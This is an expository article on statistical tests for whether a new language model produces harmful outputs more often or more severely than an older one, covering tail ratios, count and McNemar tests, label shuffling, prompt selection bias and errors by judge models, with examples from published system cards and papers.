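# Testing whether a new AI model has a heavier tail of harmful outputs than an old one

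## What a heavier tail of harmful outputs means

A language model produces its text partly at random, so one model can give many different answers, and a few may be harmful even when nearly all are harmless. To check whether a new version of a model (the new model) behaves worse than the older version (the baseline model), an evaluator can run both on a large set of prompts. A classifier, a person or a judge model (a second language model acting as grader) then gives each output a harm score, a number that is higher for worse outputs. This produces m scores for the baseline model and n for the new model.

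Harm scores tend to cluster at the harmless end of the scale. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) had GPT-2 Small, an early model without safety training, continue snippets of web text. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. Most scored close to zero, and 4.2% scored above 0.5. The distribution is how often each score occurs, and these few high scores are its upper tail. The 4.2% is not a guide to current models, but the lopsided shape is why the tail needs separate attention.

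A new model can have a heavier tail than an old one even if its average harm score is lower. Suppose 1% of the old model's outputs score 0.9 and the rest score 0.03, for an average of 0.0387. If 2% of the new model's outputs score 0.9 and the rest score 0.02, its average is 0.0376, but it produces bad outputs twice as often. Evaluators therefore choose a high score as a threshold and count the outputs above it, which are called exceedances.

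### Three claims in one phrase

A heavier tail can mean simply that the new model exceeds the threshold, t, more often than the baseline. The tail ratio, c, measures this by dividing the new model's probability of exceeding the threshold by the baseline's. If F(t) and G(t) are the probabilities that an output scores t or less for the baseline and the new model respectively, then c = (1 − G(t)) / (1 − F(t)). A ratio of 1 means the models exceed that threshold equally often, and a ratio of 2 means the new model exceeds it twice as often.

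Measured tail ratios can be large. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave Gemma-2B-IT, a small open Google model, a little extra training on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. On 2,400 prompts, the share of outputs above 0.5 on their toxicity scale rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, a tail ratio of 8. The ratio was about 7 on randomly sampled prompts and nearly 10 on prompts the researchers had selected for severe toxicity. After the same training, Llama-2-7B-chat's share fell from 6.3% to 5.8%, a ratio slightly below 1.

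A heavier tail can also mean that the outputs above the threshold are more harmful. For example, two models may each cross the threshold once in a hundred outputs, one with rude remarks and the other with usable instructions for violence. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average score of a stated worst fraction of outputs, such as the worst 1%, reflects this difference in severity, but it also changes when bad outputs become more frequent but no more severe.

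In extreme-value statistics, "heavier tail" means more narrowly that the probability of exceeding a score falls more slowly as the score rises. The tail index ξ measures this. If the probability of exceeding x shrinks like x to the power −a, then ξ = 1/a, so a larger index means a slower fall. A score capped at 1 cannot have this kind of tail, so the definition applies only to scores with no upper limit, such as an estimate of damage done.

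The following example uses invented numbers on an open-ended scale to show that some of the three claims can be true of a new model while others are false. It compares four possible new models with a baseline whose chance of exceeding x is 0.01 × (10/x)² for every x from 10 upwards.

| Model | Above 10, per 100 outputs | Above 100, per 10,000 | Above 1,000, per million | Average score of outputs above 10 | Tail index ξ |
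|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1/2 |
| Twice as many exceedances | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 1/2 |
| Each exceedance twice as far above 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 30 | 1/2 |
| Slower fall (a = 1.5) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | 2/3 |
| Half as many exceedances, slower fall | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 | 30 | 2/3 |

Doubling the number of exceedances gives a tail ratio of 2 at every threshold from 10 up and doesn't change their severity. Doubling each exceedance's distance above 10 raises the average exceedance from 20 to 30, and so does making the tail fall more slowly. These two changes give almost the same tail ratio at a score of 100. At 1,000, the ratio is 3.9 with the doubled distances and 10 with the slower fall, where it keeps growing without limit as the threshold rises.

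The model in the last row exceeds a score of 10 half as often as the baseline, but it exceeds any threshold above 40 more often. A developer who counts outputs above 10 and a critic who counts outputs above 100 could therefore disagree about which model is safer, even though both counted correctly. Anyone who reports a heavier tail should state the threshold and which of the three claims the evidence concerns.

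### What a test decides

Two lists of scores from the very same model would differ a little by luck. A two-sample test is a procedure for judging whether two lists differ by more than luck would readily explain. The evaluator begins by stating a null hypothesis, the uneventful possibility that the evidence might rule out, for instance that the two models have the same distribution of harm scores. The next step is to compute some summary of the difference between the lists. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a summary at least as extreme as the observed one. A small p-value makes the null hypothesis hard to maintain. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a common misreading.)

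By convention, many evaluators declare a difference when the p-value is 5% or less. This sets the false-positive rate at 5%, so about five out of 100 new models that are no different from their baselines will look different. Evaluators can also miss a real difference. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size. Power depends on the size of the difference, on the number of outputs collected and, as the example below shows, very much on the choice of test.

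Most textbook tests assume that scores follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, which poorly describes scores clustered near zero. A distribution-free test has the same false-positive rate whatever continuous distribution the two models share, typically because it uses only the order of the scores. If the models do not differ, every arrangement of the labels "baseline" and "new" along the sorted list is equally likely, regardless of the distribution.

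Someone deciding about a release wants to test the null hypothesis that the new model's tail is no larger than the baseline's, which includes cases where the new model is safer. The null hypothesis that the two distributions are equal is false as soon as anything changes, even something harmless. If the new model is chattier and its innocuous outputs score 0.03 where they used to score 0.02, the distributions differ, and a good general-purpose test with enough data will detect the difference.

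A one-sided count test rejects the null hypothesis only if the new model has too many exceedances. It covers both null hypotheses if, under the second, the new model is no more likely than the baseline to exceed any given score. The evaluator has set the false-positive rate at 5% for the case of equal distributions. If the new model meets the condition, its scores are distributed as if someone had taken fresh baseline outputs, lowered some of their scores and raised none. Lowering scores can remove some of the new model's exceedances but cannot add any, so false positives are most likely when the distributions are equal, and their rate stays at or below 5% throughout the wider null hypothesis.

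If the evaluator fixed the threshold in advance, the new model only has to be no more likely than the old one to exceed that threshold. If the threshold is chosen from the data, this has to hold at every threshold, which is why the condition says "nowhere". A two-sided test doesn't offer the same protection, since a much safer new model would also trigger it. The condition fails for pairs of models like the baseline and the last row of the table, whose tails cross at 40, so we can't use a result at one threshold to draw conclusions about another.

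### Fifty against a hundred

In an example with 5,000 outputs from each model, 50 baseline outputs and 100 new outputs score above the threshold, so the exceedance rates are 1% and 2% and the tail ratio is 2. The scores above the threshold have the same distribution in both samples, as do the scores below it, so the new model's exceedances are no worse than the baseline's.

Counting is the direct approach. There are 150 exceedances in all. If the models did not differ, each would be as likely to come from one model as from the other, and the new model's share would be about 75, give or take about 6. That 6 is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure. The actual figure of 100 lies 25 above 75, or 4.1 standard deviations, and statisticians call this multiple z. The same calculation with rates is

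z = (0.02 − 0.01) / √(0.015 × 0.985 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) = 0.01 / 0.00243 ≈ 4.1,

where 0.015 is the exceedance rate in the two samples together. Luck alone would produce a z that high roughly twice in 100,000 attempts. An exact count test, which does without the bell-curve approximation, leads to the same verdict.

An evaluator who wasn't thinking about tails might use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a standard general-purpose comparison. The test ranks all 10,000 scores together and adds up the new model's ranks. This sum can be converted into an estimate of the probability that a randomly chosen new score is higher than a randomly chosen baseline score, which is 50% when the models do not differ. In the example, the new score is above the threshold and the baseline score below it with probability 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and the new score is then always higher. Both scores are on the same side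 of the threshold with probability 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9704, and the new score is then higher half the time. The overall probability that the new score is higher is therefore 0.0198 + 0.4852 = 0.505.

So a new score is higher than an old one 50.5% of the time. If the models do not differ, the standard deviation of this estimate is √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)) = 0.0058. Then z is about 0.9 and the one-sided p-value is 0.19, which is too high to report a difference.

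The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does no better. It measures the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, which plot the share of outputs at or below each score. The one-sided version counts only gaps in the direction of higher new scores. Here 99% of baseline outputs and 98% of new outputs lie below the threshold, so the gap there is 0.01, and it is smaller everywhere else. To be significant at 5%, the gap would have to exceed 1.224 × √((m + n)/(mn)), or about 0.0245. The p-value is about 0.6. The largest one-sided gap between two samples of 5,000 outputs from the same model averages 0.0125, which is larger than the gap that the doubled tail produces.

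The two tests miss the change for related reasons. The rank-sum test uses every score, but the 9,850 scores below the threshold carry no information about the change and supply nearly all of the chance variation. The extra 50 bad outputs rank higher, but this shifts the rank sum less than the chance ordering of the two models' harmless outputs does. The severity of an output above the threshold affects the sum only through its rank.

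The problem with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is that it uses one critical value for the whole distribution. Near the middle, the gap between two samples of this size has a chance error of about 0.01. Near the threshold in the example, where nearly all outputs lie on one side, the chance error is only 0.0024. A gap of 0.01 is therefore ordinary in the middle but highly unusual in the tail. Because the critical value has to be large enough to prevent false alarms from the middle, the test can miss a gap of that size in the tail.

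If the true rates are 1% and 2% and each model supplies 5,000 outputs, a one-sided count comparison at the 5% level detects the difference more than 99% of the time, while the rank-sum test detects it about 22% of the time.

These tests can also mislead in the opposite direction, because they are good at detecting changes other than a heavier tail. Suppose both models have exactly 50 exceedances, but the new model's harmless outputs score slightly higher, so that a new score beats an old one 55% of the time. The rank-sum z is then 8.7, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the difference is only in the harmless outputs.

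General-purpose tests can also give conflicting results on the same data. *View From Above* (Chopra, Li and Haimes, 2024) had language models deal the cards in simulated blackjack and compared the results with random dealing. It used a chi-squared test, which compares the frequency of each outcome separately, and an Anderson–Darling test, which compares cumulative curves. For the final hands that GPT-4o dealt, the chi-squared test gave p-values below 0.001, while the Anderson–Darling test found no significant difference. A finding that two distributions differ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of difference the test detects well.

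In explaining their own choice of method, Hawkins and colleagues reasonably object that counting scores as "above" or "below" a threshold throws away information. Whether the loss matters depends on how the scores change. If every score rises a little, most of the evidence is in the body of the distribution, and counting wastes it. In the 50-against-100 example, counting wastes nothing, because the scores on each side of the threshold are spread the same way in both models and only the number on each side differs.

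Hawkins and colleagues instead compared the centres of two fitted t-distributions, which are bell-shaped curves with heavier tails than a normal distribution. Statisticians often favour these curves because a few extreme scores have little effect on the estimated centre. That helps in describing typical outputs but is a drawback in studying extreme ones. To compare the tails, I would trust their plain percentages of outputs scoring above 0.5 more than their model of the centres.

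### What developers report

Developers publish such comparisons in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model's release. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation), the rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%), compared with 96.94% (± 0.21%) for Claude Fable 5 and 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Claude Opus 5, the previous release.

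The rate of harmful responses rose from 3.06% for Fable 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1, a tail ratio of about 1.7. If the errors in the two rates are independent, the gap of 2.27 percentage points has an uncertainty of about 0.76 points. The gap is hard to attribute to chance, whether the ± figures are standard deviations of the estimates or 95% margins. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt applies, the harmful rates were 0.47% and 0.46%, a ratio of about 1.

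A rate of this kind measures only how often harmful outputs occur, and Anthropic's commentary suggests why severity should be examined separately. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. Typically the model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the responses marked as harmful actively discouraged drug use. More outputs therefore crossed a low threshold, but many of the additional ones may have been mild. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, describes a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5's, again mainly on illegal substances.

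OpenAI has reported statistical uncertainty in different ways. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's refusals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) has a table of safe-response rates by category without intervals. An asterisk marks each significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant according to an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts where the two models' responses received different verdicts.

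A category can have an asterisk even if it changed less than one without. The sexual-content category has an asterisk, and its unsafe responses rose from 14.3% to 19.4%, a tail ratio of about 1.4. The hate category has no asterisk, presumably because it had fewer prompts, even though its unsafe responses rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, a ratio of 1.8. OpenAI describes the categories without an asterisk as "comparable" to the previous model. An interval around the hate figure would have let readers judge whether a near-doubling of unsafe responses was still plausible.

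## Collecting the harm scores

A distribution-free test keeps its stated false-positive rate only if, when the models do not differ, every assignment of model labels to the harm scores is equally likely. This property, called exchangeability, lets an evaluator shuffle the labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) make the exchangeability assumption explicit for language models in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. The assumption holds when all the outputs are independent draws from one distribution. Real collections often break it because the models ran under different settings, someone chose the prompts by looking at the baseline's results, or several outputs came from the same prompt.

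### Identical prompts and settings

Both models should answer the same prompts with the same system prompt, length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). One version of the judge should score all the outputs in a single mixed batch, with the models' names removed. Otherwise a difference in procedure can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

Temperature alone can have a large effect on the rate of harmful outputs. Broadwater (2026) ran four models repeatedly on about 90 safety prompts in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed in about 8% of outputs at temperature 0 and about 3% at temperature 0.8. An evaluator who ran this model at 0 and then at 0.8 would find a tail ratio of about 0.4, even though the model was the same.

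The definition of failure can also change the comparison. Broadwater counted incoherent text as failure, and it made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs at temperature 0, so most of that improvement must have been in coherence rather than harm. At the same temperature, Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if only harmful outputs counted, 11.4 times as often if other non-refusals counted too, and 2.5 times as often if incoherent text was also included. Evaluators should settle the definition before they see any scores.

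### Prompts on which the old model failed

Developers naturally collect the prompts that led the old model to produce harmful outputs and try them on the new model. This favours the new model, even if the two models are equally harmful.

Suppose the baseline gives a harmful output 20% of the time on 1,000 risky prompts and 1% of the time on 9,000 others. Sampling one output per prompt produces about 290 harmful outputs, 200 from the risky prompts and 90 from the rest, and the evaluator keeps those 290 prompts as a test set. If the baseline answered them again, it would produce only about 41 harmful outputs (200 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.01), or 14%, because many of the original failures were due to chance. This effect is called regression to the mean. An identical new model would also score 14%, but it would look seven times safer when compared with the baseline's original 100%. A new model that was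 twice as harmful on every prompt would score 28% and still look like an improvement.

Collecting fresh baseline outputs on the selected prompts removes this error, since two identical models would then both score about 14%. But the prompts were still selected because the baseline failed on them, and the new model may fail on others. Suppose the new model has the same two failure rates, but its 1,000 risky prompts are all different from the baseline's. Both models would produce harmful outputs on 2.9% of the 10,000 prompts. On the 290 selected prompts, however, the new model would produce about 5 harmful outputs and the baseline about 41. Testing on old failures can therefore show whether the developer fixed them, but not whether the new model's tail is lighter in general.

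### Several outputs per prompt

A single output can easily miss a prompt's intermittent failures. If a prompt produces harm 2% of the time, there is a 94% chance that three outputs will all be harmless, but only a 13% chance that 100 will. Broadwater found this pattern in four models. With three outputs per prompt at temperature 0, their average safety scores were between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. With 100 outputs per prompt, the share of prompts without any failure fell for every model. Some fall was inevitable because each extra output is another chance to fail. Comparing this share between two models therefore requires the same number of outputs per prompt from each.

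Ten outputs from one prompt still say less about a model's general behaviour than single outputs from ten prompts. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much less. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts, so it is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if all outputs to a given prompt score the same. If scores have variance σ², the average of k outputs to one prompt has variance

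(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

because each of the k scores varies together with the k − 1 others. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance. With 500 prompts, 10 outputs each and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 5,000 outputs therefore carry about as much information as 5,000 / 5.5 ≈ 909 independent ones. Even unlimited outputs from the same 500 prompts would be worth only 500 / 0.5 = 1,000, so new prompts are a much better purchase than further repetition.

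Published values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), on which individuals language models name in their answers, found ρ = 0.258, so its 2,400 outputs held as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. At temperature 0, repeats can add almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, collected 6,750 responses per model by repeating 225 short scenarios, but the repeats were nearly identical. Counting them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. None of these values comes from harm scores, so evaluators should estimate ρ from their own data.

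Prompts written from the same template are also clustered. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that the standard deviation of the score on 100 mathematics problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the design effect was about 40. None of the differences between the closest pairs of leading models was significant once the analysis treated each rule as a single observation.

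Reports should also make clear whether they count prompts or responses, since responses are what users encounter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful, so the number could be anywhere from 4 to 20.

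The design effect describes one model's rate, or a comparison in which the models answered different prompts. When they answer the same prompts, it can correct in the wrong direction, as *Who Gets Named* points out. A risky prompt raises both models' scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between them. If the two models have the same σ² and ρ, the variance of the difference, relative to independent outputs, is

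1 − ρ + kρ(1 − r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' long-run average scores across prompts. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 if the same prompts are equally risky for both models (r = 1). It is 3 if r = 0.5, and 5.5, the full design effect, if r = 0. The same 5,000 outputs from each model are then worth about 10,000, 1,667 or 909 independent ones.

### Swapping labels within prompts

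Evaluators don't need to estimate any of these correlations to run a valid test. They can shuffle the model labels within each prompt and see what differences appear:

1. Calculate the chosen statistic from the real data, for example the new model's number of exceedances.
2. For each prompt, shuffle the labels "baseline" and "new" among that prompt's outputs, so that each model keeps the same number of outputs.
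3. Recalculate the statistic from the whole shuffled data set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles whose statistic was at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 10,000. This is the p-value.

The one added in the permutation p-value counts the real arrangement, which is itself one of the possible shuffles. After each shuffle, the evaluator has to recalculate everything that depends on the labels. Rauba and colleagues compare models through the similarity between pairs of outputs. They shuffle the outputs rather than the similarity scores, because each output belongs to many pairs, which makes the scores correlated and not exchangeable. Similarly, an evaluator who rescales each harm score by its model's average has to redo the rescaling after each shuffle.

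Shuffling single outputs tests the null hypothesis that the models behave the same on every prompt, which is often not the question. Suppose each model gives 10 outputs per prompt. The baseline always exceeds the threshold on 6 prompts, the new model always exceeds it on 10 other prompts, and neither model exceeds it on any remaining prompt. The new model then has 100 exceedances and the baseline has 60. Shuffling single outputs would give the new model 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so 100 is 4.4 standard deviations above average and the p-value is roughly 1 in 100,000.

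That is excellent evidence that the models behave differently on those 16 prompts. But the only evidence that the new model would do worse on new prompts of the same kind is that it did worse on 10 of the 16 and better on the other 6. To test this, the evaluator keeps each model's 10 outputs to a prompt together and tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two sets. The p-value is then the probability of at least 10 heads in 16 tosses, which is 23%.

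For a release decision, the whole-set version is usually better, because users will write prompts that the evaluator never tried. It is exact if the two models' sets of outputs are exchangeable for a randomly drawn prompt. If the models only have the same average rate, the test is approximate and needs many prompts with exceedances. This can happen when one model fails occasionally on many prompts and the other fails constantly on a few. If prompts share templates, the evaluator should swap all the outputs from a template together.

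### McNemar's test

With one output per prompt from each model, the two kinds of swapping are the same. Swapping doesn't change the exceedance count when both outputs are above the threshold or both are below it. On each remaining prompt, only one model has an exceedance, and if the models do not differ, it is equally likely to be either one, like a coin toss. This is McNemar's test, which OpenAI used for the asterisks in its GPT-5.5 Instant card.

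Suppose that in the earlier example of 50 exceedances against 100, both models answered the same 5,000 prompts, and 30 prompts produced exceedances from both. Then only the baseline exceeded the threshold on 20 prompts, and only the new model did on 70. If the models had equal exceedance rates, the expected split would be 45 each, with a standard deviation of 4.7. This gives a z of 5.3 instead of 4.1, so the overlap makes the same difference in rates stronger evidence. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains the gain by separating data noise, from the choice of prompts, and prediction noise, from the randomness of the answers. Pairing can remove much of the data noise, while repeated outputs reduce only the prediction noise.

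Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided McNemar test to detect damage from quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. They counted correct answers rather than harmful outputs, but comparing an old version with a new one works the same way. They ran several versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

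| Change to the model | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Change in accuracy (points) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different hardware | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | 0.000000000000005 |

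Rerunning the unchanged model altered the verdict on 1.3% of questions. The temperature was 0 for most of them, but tiny rounding errors can still change the text. The two 8-bit versions in the table each changed about 9% of verdicts, but only the one with the compressed cache changed them mostly for the worse. Its loss of 0.79 points is 4.2 standard deviations. An analysis that treated the two sets of answers as independent would have put it at about 1.8 standard deviations. On the larger Llama-3.3 70B, the test detected a loss of 0.29 points (p = 0.025).

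Pooling all the questions can hide a decline on one set of them. Another version of the 8B model had 577 worsened answers and 549 improved ones, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a small set of difficult science questions, 17 answers worsened and only 4 improved. A separate test of the largest drop, corrected for the six chances to find one, gave p = 0.014. An overall count of harmful outputs could hide a rise in one category of harm in the same way.

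For repeated runs, Kübler and colleagues average each question's scores and then swap the averages between models, which is whole-set swapping. They warn against entering each run as a separate pair. If every run gives the same answers, ten runs multiply both columns by ten and shrink the p-value without adding information.

They also suggest saving money by dropping questions that are unlikely to change. They ran the baseline ten times on one large benchmark and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong, almost half of the total. The remaining questions still contained 2,116 of the 2,472 changes that 4-bit weights caused. These baseline runs were separate from the comparison, so regression to the mean does not distort it. The shortcut looks unwise for harm testing, because the baseline answers most prompts safely every time and a new model's most worrying failures may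 be on those prompts.

### Tied scores

Harm scores often tie. A judge that grades outputs from 1 to 5 will give thousands of them the same grade, and a judge whose scores are capped at 1 can give many of the worst outputs that maximum score. Ties don't affect counts of outputs above a fixed threshold, such as all those graded 4 or 5, but they are a problem for tests that depend on the order of the highest scores. One such test counts the new model's outputs that score above the baseline's worst output. If that baseline output already has the maximum score, the count will be zero however harmful the new model's outputs are.

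*Tables for the two-sample location E-test based on exceeding observations* (Šidák, 1977) gives two ways to handle tied scores in a related test. Putting them in random order keeps the false-positive rate exact. Counting only strictly higher scores makes the test conservative, meaning its false-positive rate is at most the stated one.

Counting only the new outputs that score strictly above every baseline output works poorly if many outputs reach the ceiling of the harm scale, and so does breaking ties at random. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 baseline outputs and 40 of 5,000 new ones do. The strict count is zero, so the test detects no difference. Random tie-breaking puts at least five new outputs ahead of every baseline output 31% of the time. That would be significant, because if the models did not differ, the top five outputs would all be new only about once in 32 attempts. The verdict therefore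 depends on the random order, and an evaluator could keep reordering until it was favourable, so anyone who breaks ties at random should fix the random seed in advance. Comparing the number of outputs at the ceiling is much better, because 40 against 10 gives a z of 4.2.

Label swapping also works with tied scores, because it recalculates the statistic from those same scores and doesn't require them to be distinct. But when outputs of different severity all get the maximum score, no test can recover the differences between them. This ceiling also distorts estimates of the tail index.

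### Errors by the judge

The tests are valid even if the judge is bad. If two models produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, a judge that doesn't know which model wrote each output will give them the same distribution of scores. But with a bad judge, a real difference in scores may not reflect a difference in harm.

When harm is rare, false alarms can make up most of the tail. Suppose 0.1% of the baseline's outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 0.09% + 0.999% ≈ 1.09% of outputs, and 92% of those flags will be wrong. If the new model is harmful twice as often, the flagged share rises only to 1.18%, and the measured tail ratio is 1.08 instead of 2. If the new model is no more harmful but its style doubles the false-alarm rate to 2%, the flagged share rises to 2.09%, and the measured tail ratio is 1.9 instead of 1.

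A false-alarm rate of 1% would be good by recent standards. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), 20 judge configurations flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations between people and AI companions. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23% and GPT-5.4 26%. Judges may do better on more ordinary material, but accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than at recognising dangerous advice in regulated fields such as finance.

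Judges also make different errors on different models, which is worse for a comparison than a constant error rate. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge disagreed with human labels on 13.6% of texts, most often by calling harmless text hateful, and the rate varied with the model that wrote the text. *SARSteer* (2025) suggests one reason. Among 500 human-checked outputs, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. A method that changes how a model refuses can also change how many safe outputs the judge wrongly flags, so the paper is not justified in concluding that its reported safety improvement is, if anything, an underestimate.

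*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful in attacks on four models. The people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, another judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. The study included only outputs that a judge had already flagged, and an evaluator's exceedances are the same kind of sample. The title's coin-flip comparison overstates the problem for everyday use, where outputs aren't selected this way.

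Collecting more automatic ratings of each output helps only a little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Using different models also has limited benefit, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was equivalent to about two independent votes, although the panel was judging the logical relation between sentences rather than harm.

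The better check is to have people relabel every exceedance from both models, in random order and without the models' names. In the example with 50 and 100 exceedances, they would read only 150 outputs, and their labels could easily change the conclusion. If only 22% of each model's exceedances were truly harmful, 11 outputs from the baseline and 22 from the new model would remain. The tail ratio would still be 2, but the one-sided p-value would rise from about 0.00002 to 0.04.

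Relabelling exceedances cannot find harmful outputs that the judge scored too low. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, three of the judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one of them up to twenty times as often. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that an output's style could raise the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A new model could therefore look safer because its harmful outputs no longer resemble those the judge recognises.

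People should also read a random sample of each model's outputs from below the threshold, though this gives only a rough limit on how many harmful outputs the judge missed. If they find nothing harmful among 500 of the baseline's 4,950 such outputs, the judge could still have missed up to about 30 (0.6%), compared with the 50 it caught. They should also read any outputs that the judge refused to score. One judge in *UDHRBench* had a safety filter that blocked misaligned responses more often than others, so dropping the unscored outputs would have removed some of the worst ones from the tail.

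## Counting new outputs above the baseline's worst score

The simplest test for a heavier tail counts the new model's outputs that score above the baseline's highest harm score. S. Rosenbaum published tables for this test in 1954. *Critical Values For Four Nonparametric And/Or Distribution-Free Tests Of Location* (Fay, 2002) supplies a program that calculates how large the count must be to be statistically significant.

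A count of one is very weak evidence that the new model has a heavier tail. If the models do not differ, the new model produces the worst output overall half the time when each supplies the same number of outputs, and two-thirds of the time when the new model supplies twice as many. The new model may therefore have produced the worst answer yet only because someone ran it more often.

### How many exceedances are enough

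To find the p-value, imagine all m + n scores sorted from highest to lowest. If the models do not differ, every arrangement of the labels is equally likely, so the highest score belongs to the new model with probability n/(m + n). If it does, n − 1 of the remaining m + n − 1 labels are "new", and the second-highest score is also new with probability (n − 1)/(m + n − 1). Continuing down the list gives

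P(h or more) = n/(m + n) × (n − 1)/(m + n − 1) × … × (n − h + 1)/(m + n − h + 1).

The formula doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores, so the test is distribution-free. When the two samples are the same size, the first factor is 1/2 and the later ones are slightly smaller, so the probability is at most 2 to the power −h. The table gives the probability for four pairs of sample sizes.

| New outputs above the baseline's worst (h) | 50 from each model | 5,000 from each | 5,000 baseline, 10,000 new | 10,000 baseline, 5,000 new |
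|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.1% | 12.5% | 29.6% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.41% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 0.14% |
| 7 | 0.62% | 0.78% | 5.8% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 0.29% | 0.39% | 3.9% | 0.02% |

With equal samples, five exceedances are enough for significance at the 5% level. For samples of 27 to 50, Fay gives critical values of 5, 6, 7 and 8 at the one-sided 5%, 2.5%, 1% and 0.5% levels. These values also work for all larger equal samples, because 2^−h, where h is the number of exceedances, is below the required level for each. With 15 or fewer outputs per model, four exceedances can be enough at the 5% level.

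Suppose that each model supplies 5,000 outputs, the baseline's worst output scores 0.91, and six new outputs score higher. The p-value is 1.6%. If the evaluator already had 10,000 baseline outputs and collected 5,000 from the new model, three exceedances would be enough for significance at the 5% level, since 5,000/15,000 × 4,999/14,999 × 4,998/14,998 is 3.7%. With 5,000 baseline outputs and 10,000 new ones, the evaluator would need eight.

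The formula can be badly wrong if several outputs share a prompt. Suppose each model answered every prompt ten times, and all five exceedances came from one prompt. When the evaluator swaps whole sets of outputs, a single coin toss determines which model gets the top five scores, so the p-value is 50% rather than 3.1%. If each model answered every prompt once and the exceedances came from five different prompts, all five tosses would have to favour the new model, and the p-value would be exactly 1 in 32.

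The test often fails to detect a tail that is only moderately heavier. In the earlier example with 50 baseline exceedances and 100 new ones, each of the highest scores comes from the new model with probability 2/3, so the top five all come from the new model only about 13% of the time.

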